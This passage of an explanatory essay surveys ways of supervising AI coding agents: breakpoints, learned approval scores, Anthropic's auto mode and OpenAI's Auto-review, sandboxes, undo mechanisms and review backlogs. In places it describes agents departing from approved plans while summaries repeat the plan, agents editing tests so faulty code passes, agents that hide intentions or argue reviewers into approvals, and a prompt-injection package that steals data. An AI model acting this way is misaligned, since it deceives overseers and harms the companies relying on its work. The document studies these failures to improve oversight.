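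Training can make a model more likely to stop at the right moment, but can't guarantee that it will. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to their description. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, want software outside the agent to enforce the important limits, "without relying on any individual agent's self-restraint". In their design, a developer specifies an application's agents, tools, data sources and breakpoints, and what each agent may do. Other software checks the agents' interactions against this specification as the application runs. The clean-up script could then reach the live database only through a breakpoint. But an agent that also held the database password might connect directly, so the company would have to block that route too.

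### How Hedwig adjusts its stops

Hedwig, the coding agent that Shukla and colleagues built after their survey, combines fixed rules with earned autonomy. A developer can state rules in ordinary language. Hedwig turns a rule such as "never write to files under config/prod/" into a hard constraint, which its software enforces whatever the model proposes. Softer guidance, such as a preference for reusing existing code, is added to the model's instructions when relevant to the task.

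For actions that no hard constraint settles, Hedwig estimates whether the developer would approve. It uses logistic regression, a standard method for turning several measurements into a score between zero and one:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₃x₁₃))

The x values are 13 features of the proposed action, such as the size of the change, how much other code it could affect and how often the developer has refused similar actions. The weights, w, set how much each feature counts, and b is a constant. In a demonstration, Hedwig approved actions silently if they scored above 0.90. It also approved those between 0.20 and 0.90, but marked them for inspection after the run. It stopped to ask about actions that scored below 0.20.

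Every approval or refusal adjusts the weights. Three refusals on a file make Hedwig more cautious with that file, while five approvals make it less likely to request approval. The developer can also withdraw trust from one kind of change without erasing the rest of the history. When a session ends, Hedwig reports how many stops came from its rules and scores and how many came from the model, which may stop when it is uncertain or about to depart from the plan. If the developer finds the stops excessive, they can see which source to adjust.

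The threshold of 0.20 is lenient. If the score is a fair estimate, Hedwig will make a change even when there is only a one-in-four chance that the developer would approve it. That can be reasonable for code that the developer can restore with one command, but it would be reckless for customer emails. Hedwig does not yet take reversibility into account, so its learned score would not directly reflect this difference.

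Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Anthropic's Claude Code on two small programming tasks, which produced 11 file changes. They invented a cautious developer and a permissive one. Hedwig had learned each developer's preferences from 20 invented decisions, repeated three times, while Claude Code received them as written instructions. A separate AI model judged that the cautious developer would want to see four of the changes and the permissive developer none.

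| Developer and agent | Stops | Needed stops made | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, Hedwig | 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious, Claude Code | 2 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive, Hedwig | 4 | None needed | 4 |
| Permissive, Claude Code | 0 | None needed | 0 |

For the cautious developer, Claude Code changed two function signatures (the inputs and outputs that other code relies on) without asking, despite instructions to ask first. This shows that a model can overlook a written rule, but not how often, because the researchers ran each condition once and no real developers took part. They also left out Claude Code's usual permission prompts, which would have appeared regardless of the instructions.

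Hedwig may also have learned the wrong lessons. In a separate illustration, the weight on risky kinds of change moved towards automatic approval for the cautious developer and towards a stop for the permissive one, the reverse of what it should have learned from their histories. Earned autonomy also risks the feedback loop that Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi fear, since an agent may stop asking about a file after five careless approvals. Hedwig reduces this danger by recording how carefully the developer reviews changes and by running the project's tests, though subtle bugs can pass the tests too.

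### When the run departs from the plan

The main objection to breakpoints is that approving a plan helps only as far as the agent follows it. Developers often seem to assume that it will. Those whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed worked hard on their plans, going through several drafts with the agent, questioning its choices and dividing large jobs into small ones. One wrote the core of the code themselves when the agent kept misunderstanding the task. Once the run began, they rarely watched it. "I don't care what it does in between," one said. When they reviewed the result, several treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done.

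The interviews show that this habit exists, but they don't measure how many errors it lets through. They took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Most of the tasks were small, which made it less risky to skip the monitoring. Skipping it on a job that lasts several hours would leave much more of the agent's work unseen.

In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 developers use agents on tasks of about 40 minutes and asked each to draw a diagram of how they supervised the agents. For many, writing the plan had become the same thing as instructing the agent. They also drew a separate stage for waiting, when they did other work or, in one case, watched YouTube. One participant said that a plan "cannot capture all of my intent" and that the agent guesses the rest, so the gaps appear only at review.

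Park and colleagues then analysed 102 Reddit threads about coding agents from May to August 2026. Developers described agents that changed the criteria for success as they went, added work outside the plan, or built on their own earlier assumptions over a long session. Planning had not replaced review in these discussions. In the first 30 threads, the researchers marked 366 passages about review and 204 about planning, although the amount people write about a stage is only a rough guide to the effort they spend on it.

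A departure from the plan can look reasonable to the agent. In the clean-up, the approved plan might be to merge accounts that have the same name and email address. The agent finds many misspelt first names, so it relaxes the rule to the same surname and email address. Its final summary repeats the wording of the plan. An engineer who takes the plan as a record of the run will then approve a script that merges the accounts of brothers and sisters who share an email address.

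Part of the cause is how language models work. Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Externalization in LLM Agents* that a model can use only a limited amount of text at a time and often works out a long procedure from scratch instead of following it consistently. Like a shopping list, an external record helps because recognising an item is easier than recalling it.

This supports the simplest reply to the objection, which is to keep the plan visible throughout the run. Some of the Reddit users had the agent refer back to the plan at every step, or used a tool that repeated the goal at the end of the model's text before each prompt. The reviewer also needs the plan, next to a log of what the agent did. Otherwise the engineer in the example can't tell that the matching rule changed.

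Another reply is to stop the agent when it departs from the plan. Developers on Reddit broke work into small units and wrote down what would count as finishing each one, such as a particular test passing with no changes outside one file. Some also listed in advance the files the agent could touch. They enforced some of these rules with hooks, small programs that run automatically at set moments, such as after every edit. Unlike a written instruction, a hook runs whether or not the model judges it relevant.

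Park and colleagues report these methods but did not test whether they work, and they chose threads that discussed supervision unusually often. Software can also compare a run with a plan only where the plan contains something it can check. A list of permitted files would not reveal the looser matching rule, because the agent made that change in a script it was supposed to edit. A limit on merges might reveal it if the plan was written for 300 merges and the script proposed 900. Hedwig's model can itself report departures from the plan, including differences in meaning as well as in numbers, but only if it detects them.

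Stopping at every departure would also cause false alarms. A capable agent should change course when it discovers that families share email addresses, and the engineer may be glad it did. If most stops are for improvements like this, the engineer will start approving them without much thought, and approval fatigue will return. The company could let the agent change its method freely and stop it only if the set of affected customers changes.

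For some steps, the company can remove the gap by having the engineer approve the finished script and the list of merges it produced on the copy, instead of a plan. Other software then checks that nobody has altered the script and runs it on the live system. The agent can't depart from what the engineer approved because it has no choices left to make. The live data may have changed since the test, so the software should also halt if the new list of merges differs from the approved one. This works for steps the agent can rehearse, but not for answering customers who reply to the emails.

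## The case for automated review, with people called in by exception

A breakpoint protects only against dangers that someone has predicted, and permission prompts tire the person who answers them. An automated reviewer may avoid both problems, because it doesn't get tired and can stop a dangerous action that nobody predicted. The reviewer does the routine checking, and people see only the actions it cannot decide on.

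Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Prompts therefore rarely change what happens, though this doesn't prove that users are careless, since most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic says. A user refuses about three prompts in a hundred, but has to stay alert through all of them to catch those three. The agent also sits idle while it waits for an answer. Inc. Russia reports that in Anthropic's study of its own staff, agents spent 80% of session time waiting for a person, though this may include time after they had finished a piece of work.

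The approval rate alone is not enough to justify automated review. Automated review improves on prompts only if the reviewer recognises most dangerous actions and people make better judgements about the few cases sent to them than they did when they were prompted more often.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Auto mode in Claude Code puts a second Claude model in the place of the person who answers prompts. Anthropic calls this model a classifier. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post of March 2026, explains the original design, and Anthropic's *Permission modes* documents the current one. When the agent proposes a tool call, the software works through these steps:

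1. **Fixed rules.** Users can write rules that allow, refuse or ask about particular commands, and these apply first. Auto mode suspends the broadest "allow" rules, such as one that lets the agent run any Python script, because the most damaging commands could otherwise skip review.
2. **Exempt actions.** The agent can read files and edit those in its project folder without review. Developers can usually recover an earlier version of a project file. Edits to a few sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings, are not exempt.
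3. **A fast check.** Almost everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. It first gives a bare yes or no, under instructions to block when in doubt.
4. **A slower check.** If the fast check flags the action, the reviewer examines the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. This clears many of the false alarms that a cautious first check produces.
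5. **The result.** A permitted action runs. After a block, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer method instead of a way around the block.

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the commands the agent has issued. The software removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had approved a deletion. It also removes the results that tools return, because a web page or file may contain a prompt injection (text planted to hijack an AI system). A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

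Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer the agent's messages and the tool results, but this made it worse at catching agents that had exceeded their instructions. With only the commands, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. The chosen design still leaves out some useful context. If the agent looks up which of two databases is the disposable copy, the reviewer sees the name in the next command but not the lookup that produced it.

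The many actions the reviewer blocks by default include changes to production systems (those that customers or colleagues rely on), mass deletion of cloud storage, and attempts to weaken security settings. The user can clear most blocks by naming the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. A general request such as "clean up the repo" is not enough, and consent normally covers one action. The user can also forbid something in conversation, but a written rule is more dependable because the reviewer may no longer see the message after the software condenses a long session.

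Sending private data to an outside destination is in a stricter category that Anthropic designed the reviewer never to approve. A user who wants to do it must leave auto mode or run the command personally. The reviewer should therefore block the agent that sent the customer list to an outside service, and no message should be able to lift that block. The company could still permit the transfer in advance by listing the service as trusted.

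After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts return. It resumes when the user approves the blocked action. Unattended runs usually have no prompts to return to. In March 2026 the software ended such a run when it reached either limit, but it now refuses the action and lets the agent continue. This saves work when the blocks are false alarms, but gives an agent pursuing a harmful result more attempts to find a version that passes review.

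### A test that runs and a live run that doesn't

Suppose the engineer asks for the database clean-up, with a test on the copy first. The agent writes its script in the project folder, which needs no review. It then issues a command to run the script on the copy. This command goes to the reviewer even if the engineer once allowed all Python scripts, because auto mode has suspended that rule. The reviewer has instructions to assess what the script would do, not just the command that starts it. The script alters a disposable copy, and the engineer asked for the test, so the fast check should let the command through.

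The agent next tries to run the same script on the live database. The fast check flags it. The slower check matches it to the rule against changes to production systems, then looks for the engineer's consent. The engineer asked for a clean-up but never told the agent to run this script on the live system, so the reviewer should block it. The agent can then show the engineer the test results and ask for permission. If the engineer tells it to run that script on the live customer database, the reviewer can allow that one run.

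None of this is certain, because the reviewer is a language model interpreting rules written in ordinary English. It also has to recognise the live database. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, for remote connections the reviewer treats names containing "prod" or "production" as sensitive until the company lists its own. A live database named "customers-main" would be harder to recognise.

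### From preview to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a middle path between constant approval and no checks, and still recommended isolated environments. Anthropic added the Pro plan in May. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, in *PSA*). Anthropic then announced that most Claude apps on those plans would follow in the last week of October. According to its current documentation, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan, with exceptions such as organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law.

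The rules are still changing. Anthropic's release notes for November 2026 describe one change that tightens review and another that loosens it (Anthropic, 2026). In some sessions that share no usage data with Anthropic, Claude Code used to send its own request to a reviewer when Anthropic's servers couldn't check an action. Now it asks about the action or refuses it. Three days after that change, Anthropic let extensions that Claude has written for Claude Code switch on without asking in auto mode. These extensions' tool calls no longer raise permission prompts, even if the user has written a rule requiring one, though rules that forbid an action still apply.

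### What people did before

Manual approval was much weaker in practice than the name suggests. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that allowed some shell commands without a prompt. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that starts a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can also delete files or send data. The share of users with rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off.

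OpenAI found similar habits among its own staff. A sizeable minority of internal users let every command beginning with "python" run outside the usual technical limits, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026).

These shortcuts lower the standard an automated reviewer has to beat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful engineer would stop 90% of the dangerous commands shown in a prompt. If a quarter of sessions show no prompts, and rules hide half the dangerous commands in the rest, people see only 37.5% of the dangerous commands and stop about 34%. An automated reviewer that examined all of them and stopped 60% would do far better, even though it would miss many more of the commands it examined than the careful engineer would.

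Anthropic's figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. Anthropic tells users to switch off the checks only in isolated environments, so some sessions without checks may have run where an agent could do little damage. The new default also affects users differently. Users with broad "allow" rules gain a check, because auto mode suspends those rules. People who had chosen to skip all checks by default keep that setting unless they agree to change it. Those who read each prompt carefully lose the prompts unless they switch back, and Anthropic concedes in its engineering post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for them. The case for the wider default therefore relies more on a study in which 1,053 paid testers stopped far fewer dangerous commands than auto mode did.

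Anthropic also reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. This is a vendor's comparison of people who adopted auto mode with people who did not, so it can't show that auto mode caused the difference. The whole gap could exist because developers who already submitted more pull requests were more likely to adopt it. The count also omits the time colleagues spend reviewing the extra changes.

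### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of a sandbox

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, which limits what files it can change and whether it can use the network. It must ask before going beyond those limits. With Auto-review, a separate Codex agent answers these requests instead of the user, and the sandbox stays the same, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

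Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The agent carried out 9,280 inside the sandbox, where it needed no approval. Of the 720 requests to go outside, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three. A person spending twenty seconds on each of the 720 requests would have needed four hours.

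| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What goes to the reviewer | Most actions other than reading files and editing the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox or use tools that need approval |
| What the reviewer reads | User messages and commands, without the agent's explanations or tool results | User messages, the agent's visible messages, commands and tool results |
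| After repeated blocks | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | The agent's turn ends after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
| If the user disagrees with a block | A specific instruction clears most blocks for one action | The user can approve one retry, which the reviewer checks again and may refuse |

In the clean-up, Codex could test the script on a copy inside its project folder without review. The live run would need network access, which the sandbox withholds by default, so the request would go to the reviewer. But if the company gave the sandbox direct access to the live database, the dangerous run could go ahead without review. Claude Code also has an optional sandbox, which users can combine with auto mode.

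OpenAI and Anthropic also disagree about whether a reviewer should read tool results. These can help Codex's reviewer, Auto-review, confirm that an address belongs to the disposable copy, but they can also contain instructions planted for the reviewer. Auto-review can run read-only checks too, though it rarely does. Anthropic's tests supported withholding tool results, but they covered only its own reviewer. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands, and OpenAI does not expect a system of this type to offer firm guarantees.

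### A reviewer from the same family

In both products the reviewer belongs to the same family of models as the agent, so they may make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent attempts something harmful in one run out of 100, and the reviewer misses a tenth of harmful actions in general. If their mistakes are unrelated, harm gets through in one run out of 1,000. But if both misread the same kinds of request, the reviewer might miss half of this agent's harmful actions, and harm would get through in one run out of 200.

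Anthropic's own account contains some sign of this. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but accepted a vague request as consent, which is the mistake an overeager agent makes. Vaughan (2026) raises a related concern about Codex, citing GitHub data in which AI products left fewer comments when they reviewed code from their own agents. That evidence is weaker, because reviewing code is a different job from approving actions, and fewer comments could mean the code had fewer faults.

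Trębacz and colleagues reply that the two models have different jobs. The agent has to finish a task, so it may treat an approval as an obstacle, while the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Anthropic also removes the agent's explanations from what the reviewer sees, which stops the agent's bad reasoning from spreading to the reviewer. These measures help when the agent acts too readily or argues too persuasively, but not when both models lack a relevant fact, such as that the company's oldest customers order by phone and never log in.

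A company can build its own reviewer, perhaps with a model from another supplier. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype by Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro. It sent each proposed action to a small model, which approved the routine ones, about 90% of the total, and passed sensitive ones to a person over Slack. Zhou dropped the prototype when Anthropic released auto mode.

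Even an unrelated reviewer could miss deliberate deception. OpenAI warns that an agent hiding its intentions might make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check. Both companies suggest monitoring the agent's reasoning as well as its actions.

### When people stop watching

Users may relax because they know a reviewer is there. Vorwerck, who works for Anthropic, reports that Claude now runs nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Zhou opens three or four sessions at once and checks them when he needs to. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, says employees no longer have to monitor their agents for hours. These accounts are meant as recommendations, but they also describe people who see less of the work.

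The handover after repeated blocks is a likely point of failure. The prompt may reach an engineer who has not looked at the session for an hour and no longer knows enough about what the agent is doing to judge the prompt. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so in the clean-up it might choose its own definition of a duplicate account. The reviewer is unlikely to block this, because its job is to stop dangerous actions, not to check what the company wants. The engineer can prevent this by telling the agent in the original request to ask clarifying questions.

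Supporters of automated review answer that few people were watching closely before, and that the time saved can go to the decisions that matter. Some of Anthropic's customers use it this way. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, turns off auto mode and checks each tool call himself when he works on production systems. Zhou reviews Claude's draft comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and the manager at Garner Health stopped auto mode from approving emails and Slack messages. These examples show that people can divide their attention sensibly, but they don't show that most people do, because Anthropic selected the customers.

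Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure by hand. At the database company, an engineer should therefore still look at the live run, however good the automated reviewer is. The engineer can write a rule that forces a prompt at that point while auto mode handles the rest. Such a rule matches a command as written, so a rule for "git push" misses the same operation with an extra option between the two words. A hook that inspects the whole command is a safer way to enforce the stop.

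### Who tests the reviewer

Anthropic supplies the agent, the reviewer and most of the evidence that the reviewer works, and it profits when customers leave agents running for longer. OpenAI is in the same position with Codex. Both companies have opened their reviewers to some outside scrutiny. OpenAI has published the code for Auto-review and the policy it applies. Anthropic paid outside organisations, Apollo Research and Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode, partly with attacks that it had not seen. Such tests are harder to tune for than internal ones, but Anthropic still commissioned them and published the results in the announcement of its new default.

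Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about the security of AI tools, accepts much of Anthropic's case in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). He agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that auto mode would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study of testers. He worries more about prompt injection than accidents, and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about it.

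The main claim for automated review is that none of the 720 attacks in Trajectory Labs' evaluation succeeded with auto mode on. These were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, so they were less varied than 720 separate attacks would be. With auto mode off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, so the evaluation is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the reviewer's effectiveness.

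Willison describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for a third-party package include a command to fetch model files before running the tests. The command looks like ordinary preparation, but the program it downloads copies all the data it can find and sends it to the attacker. Auto mode's default rules block commands that download and run code, but they allow the agent to install packages that the project already lists. An attacker who got a malicious package onto that list might not be blocked, because the harmful step is inside code that the reviewer never reads.

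He prefers to protect against this by running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm if triggered in the wrong way. If an agent worked on a copy of the database with invented names and addresses, and had no password for the live system, there would be no customer data for such a package to steal.

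## The case for letting agents run unattended inside limits

The limits that stop an attacker from stealing customer data also protect a company from its own agent's mistakes. If the agent in the database clean-up can reach only a disposable copy, the worst it can do overnight is ruin the copy, so nobody needs to watch. In the morning the engineer inspects the result and keeps or deletes it. Supporters want to limit what an agent can reach, make its work easy to discard, and judge the result instead of the steps.

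Limits on what an agent can do partly answer the case for live monitoring. A reviewer who sees only the finished database can't tell whether the agent sent the customer list to an outside service along the way, but running the agent on a machine with no network connection prevents this. Leaving an agent alone therefore makes sense, provided that the limits rule out any serious harm that the result would not show and that judging the result takes less effort than following the run.

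### Checking after the action

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed that people check what an agent's action did after it has run, which they called post-facto validation. People at the time usually read a model's code or command before using it. Patil and colleagues argued that this is often harder, because code is difficult to understand and its effects are easier to see. They suggest that someone baking a cake does better to taste it than to check the recipe, but concede that for an audit report it may be better to check the process. The clean-up falls between these two cases, because the engineer can count the remaining customers and look at the merged pairs, but the merged table doesn't show why the agent decided that two customers were the same person.

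When an agent runs unattended, its actions have already happened by the time anyone checks them. GoEX, an open-source software system, therefore relies on undoing actions and, where that is impossible, on "damage confinement", which limits the worst outcome to what the user can tolerate. A user might let an agent order a pizza, and risk it going to the wrong address, without giving the agent access to their bank account.

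GoEX offers two ways to undo a change to a database. In the first, the model writes each operation and another to reverse it, and GoEX tests the pair on a small mock database. Other people can keep using the real database, but the test may miss a mistake in the reversal. In the second, GoEX holds the change open as an unfinished transaction until the user commits or cancels it. The database guarantees that cancelling works, but other users may have to wait. A company can't make its customers wait all night for an engineer to commit or cancel a change, so the second method suits a copy of the database better than the live system.

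### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox, usually a container or a virtual machine, confines an agent's commands to chosen files and connections. These limits are hard to choose well. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files and listed a badly fitting sandbox among the causes of 41. Some sandboxes blocked tests or builds that needed files elsewhere. The software then offered to run the command outside the sandbox, and repeated offers pushed users to switch the sandbox off. A sandbox also doesn't protect the files inside it, which the agent can still delete.

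Restricted credentials limit what an agent can do to the systems it can reach. GoEX keeps the user's keys on the user's device and supplies only those for the service a task needs. Patil and colleagues also suggest replacing real keys with dummies in the text the model reads, and letting an agent read email but not send it. For the clean-up, the company would not give the agent a password for the live database or permission to send messages.

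Mistakes made on a copy of the data do little harm, but someone has to decide what goes into the copy. Invented names and addresses protect customers' privacy, but they may also leave out the problems the agent needs to find, such as misspelt first names and families that share an email address. A copy of the real records would include these problems, but isolating it would matter much more.

### Making the work easy to discard

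Version control software such as Git saves successive versions of files so that a developer can return to an earlier one. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git tracks only selected files in a project, often leaves out sensitive and large ones, and keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a coding agent, OpenDev, that keeps a second, hidden repository outside the project and saves the files there at every step that changes them.

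Staging keeps changes away from the real files until a person approves them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that diverts an agent's edits, deletions and renamings into a separate store. The agent sees its changes as if they had taken effect, while the original files stay unchanged. The agent can't commit its own work, so at the end the user reviews the net effect and either commits it or throws it away.

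After each command, YoloFS also saves a snapshot that the agent can return to and shows the agent which files changed. Agents noticed and undid the damage in eight of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the agent mistook the damage for part of the job, but the changes were still only staged, so a user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it (99% of the time) and needed fewer decisions from the user. YoloFS still asks the user before an agent reads a sensitive file, such as one containing a password, because reading can't be undone.

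Other researchers have built snapshots into the agent's working cycle. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) treats every tool call as a transaction, with a snapshot before it runs. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's environment and the text it was working from, and adds a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent doesn't repeat them. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) can also duplicate a saved state, so that an agent can try alternatives side by side. In the clean-up, one branch could match accounts by email address and another by email address and first name, and the engineer would review only the better result. An agent that used Planarian to retry in a Mario platform game scored 15 times as high as one without it, though retrying works unusually well in a game that gives quick, clear scores.

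Snapshots work less well once other people have made further changes, because restoring one, such as last night's backup of a live database, erases those changes too. *EvoUndo* (2026) reports a test that required undoing one change while keeping a later, valid one. Restoring the full snapshot always removes the later change, so it failed in all 300 attempts. Recovery programs that a language model wrote for the particular change succeeded in 243 of 300 attempts when the later change was in a different part of the system, but in only 131 of 300 when both changes affected the same part.

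### Compensating for what nobody can rewind

Many outside services don't offer snapshots. For these, engineers use compensating actions, which cancel the effect of earlier actions, as a refund cancels a payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) traces the method to the saga pattern, in which a programmer divides a long job into short steps and pairs each step with one that compensates for it.

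Planarian does this for databases through a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and the service. For each change, the proxy runs three statements as a single transaction. The first saves the rows the change will affect, the second makes the change, and the third records which rows it touched. To undo a merge, Planarian restores the rows the merge altered or deleted and removes any it added. It undoes the latest change first, so if the agent merged account A into B and then B into C, Planarian has to separate B from C before it can separate A from B. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, managing saved states made system and database tasks take 1% to 3% longer.

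Planarian's guarantee assumes that nobody else is changing the same data, which is true of a copy but not of a live customer database. If a customer updates an address an hour after a merge, restoring the saved row would erase the new address.

### The clean-up, overnight

| Step | Inside the limits | If something is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the schema | The agent reads it from the copy | Nothing to undo |
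| Writing and testing the script | The agent tries several matching rules, each on its own copy | Delete the copies |
| The live run | After the engineer approves the script in the morning, other software runs it and saves each record first | Reverse individual merges, if nobody has changed those records since |
| The emails | The agent writes drafts and can't send them | Edit or delete the drafts; nothing can recall an email once it has gone out |

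None of these means can cover the emails. Planarian rejects a request it can't compensate for, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* requires explicit authorization for such actions. Either rule puts a breakpoint before the emails, so the agent can work unattended only up to that point.

Undoing an agent's work can even cause new harm. If the company restores the agent to a point before it sent the emails, the agent may send them again unless the software kept a separate record of sending them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares recovery systems published in 2026 and finds that none removes the need to deal with effects that have already reached outside services.

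### Work that is ready by morning

Some engineers already leave agents running overnight. Kai Zhou, the Nuro engineer who runs several sessions at once, told Vorwerck that an agent he started at 10 p.m. ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. His team uses such agents to improve its self-driving software's scores. An agent studies cases the software missed, drafts a proposal, runs experiments and tries again. Another team at Nuro has agents reduce a program's memory use. Anthropic published these customer accounts on its own blog, and they don't include how many of the pull requests were worth merging. The agents ran in auto mode, so an automated reviewer was checking many of their actions.

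Both jobs suit unattended work because the agent has a number to improve and an engineer can close a bad pull request. But an agent can improve the number without doing the job. Some of the reports Zhong and colleagues collected describe agents that changed the tests so that faulty code would pass. A company that judges an agent by its results should therefore keep the tests and scoring data where the agent can't edit them.

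### The checking piles up at the end

Suppose a developer runs three agents a night, each agent opens three pull requests, and the developer can review six a day. After five days, 15 are waiting. The developer can let the queue grow, review faster, or approve some without reading them.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling output with AI. The company kept pace by routing work around human reviewers rather than reviewing faster, and the queue for substantive reviews never returned to its earlier speed. Of the 802 developers studied, 564 had at least three active months. In that group, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI tools probably account for only part of this increase. When the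 researchers compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they put the gain from AI at about 1.46 times, though developers had chosen when to adopt the tools.

The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The company covered the difference mostly with automated review.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
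|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These shares understate the change because the total was growing. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company produced about 310 in April 2026. If the earlier shares hold for early 2025, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment also rose, from about 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work even though they covered a smaller share of the total.

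People did not single out AI-written code for less attention. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and found that AI-written ones were about as likely as others to receive a human review, though they took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar result across 224 organisations. People reviewed AI-written pull requests less often, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that 61% of agent-written pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review, although a maintainer can read a change without leaving a record.

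Quality did not visibly collapse when review became lighter at the company that He and colleagues studied, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. But that share does not measure outages, undetected defects or code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The study also did not separate unattended runs from supervised ones, so the backlog it describes comes from AI coding in general.

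Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked the effect of AI tools from writing code through to releasing software. Using data on more than 100,000 people, they matched developers on GitHub who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier. Autocomplete raised the number of commits (saved units of changed code) by about 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and agents that work alone until they finish brought it to 180%. Yet the number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%.

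Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the stages that people still carry out, such as reviewing changes and launching products. In their model, more code is a poor substitute for the human effort that follows it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that one could not replace the other at all. With equal weights for illustration, the relation between output, code (X) and human effort (H) is:

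output = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code (X) and human effort (H) both start at 1, doubling the code alone raises output by about 21%, and even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26%. The researchers inferred the bottleneck from the pattern of results and did not observe reviewers at work, and their GitHub data mostly describe public projects. Still, the pattern suggests that the time a company saves by not watching its agents is worth little unless it uses some of that time to judge what the agents produce.

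He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for review as well as output, and decide in advance which changes may go through without human review. A company could also refuse to start new overnight runs while earlier results still await review. That would waste some of the agents' time, which is much cheaper than an engineer's.

### Means of repair that nobody describes

An undo mechanism protects a company only if it exists and works. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined how clearly 63 public documents about agents described the controls on an agent's actions. Of these, 46 were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. While 37 documents clearly described monitoring traces, such as logs and histories of tool calls, only six did so for the placement of breakpoints and two for recovery.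 Another 38 described recovery in part. To count as clear on recovery, a document had to give a way to undo, compensate for, pause or repair an effect outside the agent, and retrying the task did not count.

The audit measures what people disclose, not what their systems can do. Only two documents made clear that recovery was missing, and many of the research papers were about something else. Shi and DiFranzo also chose the documents for their detail instead of sampling at random, and one person coded them all. So the figures don't mean that only two agents in 63 have an undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works, but it also counts publications.

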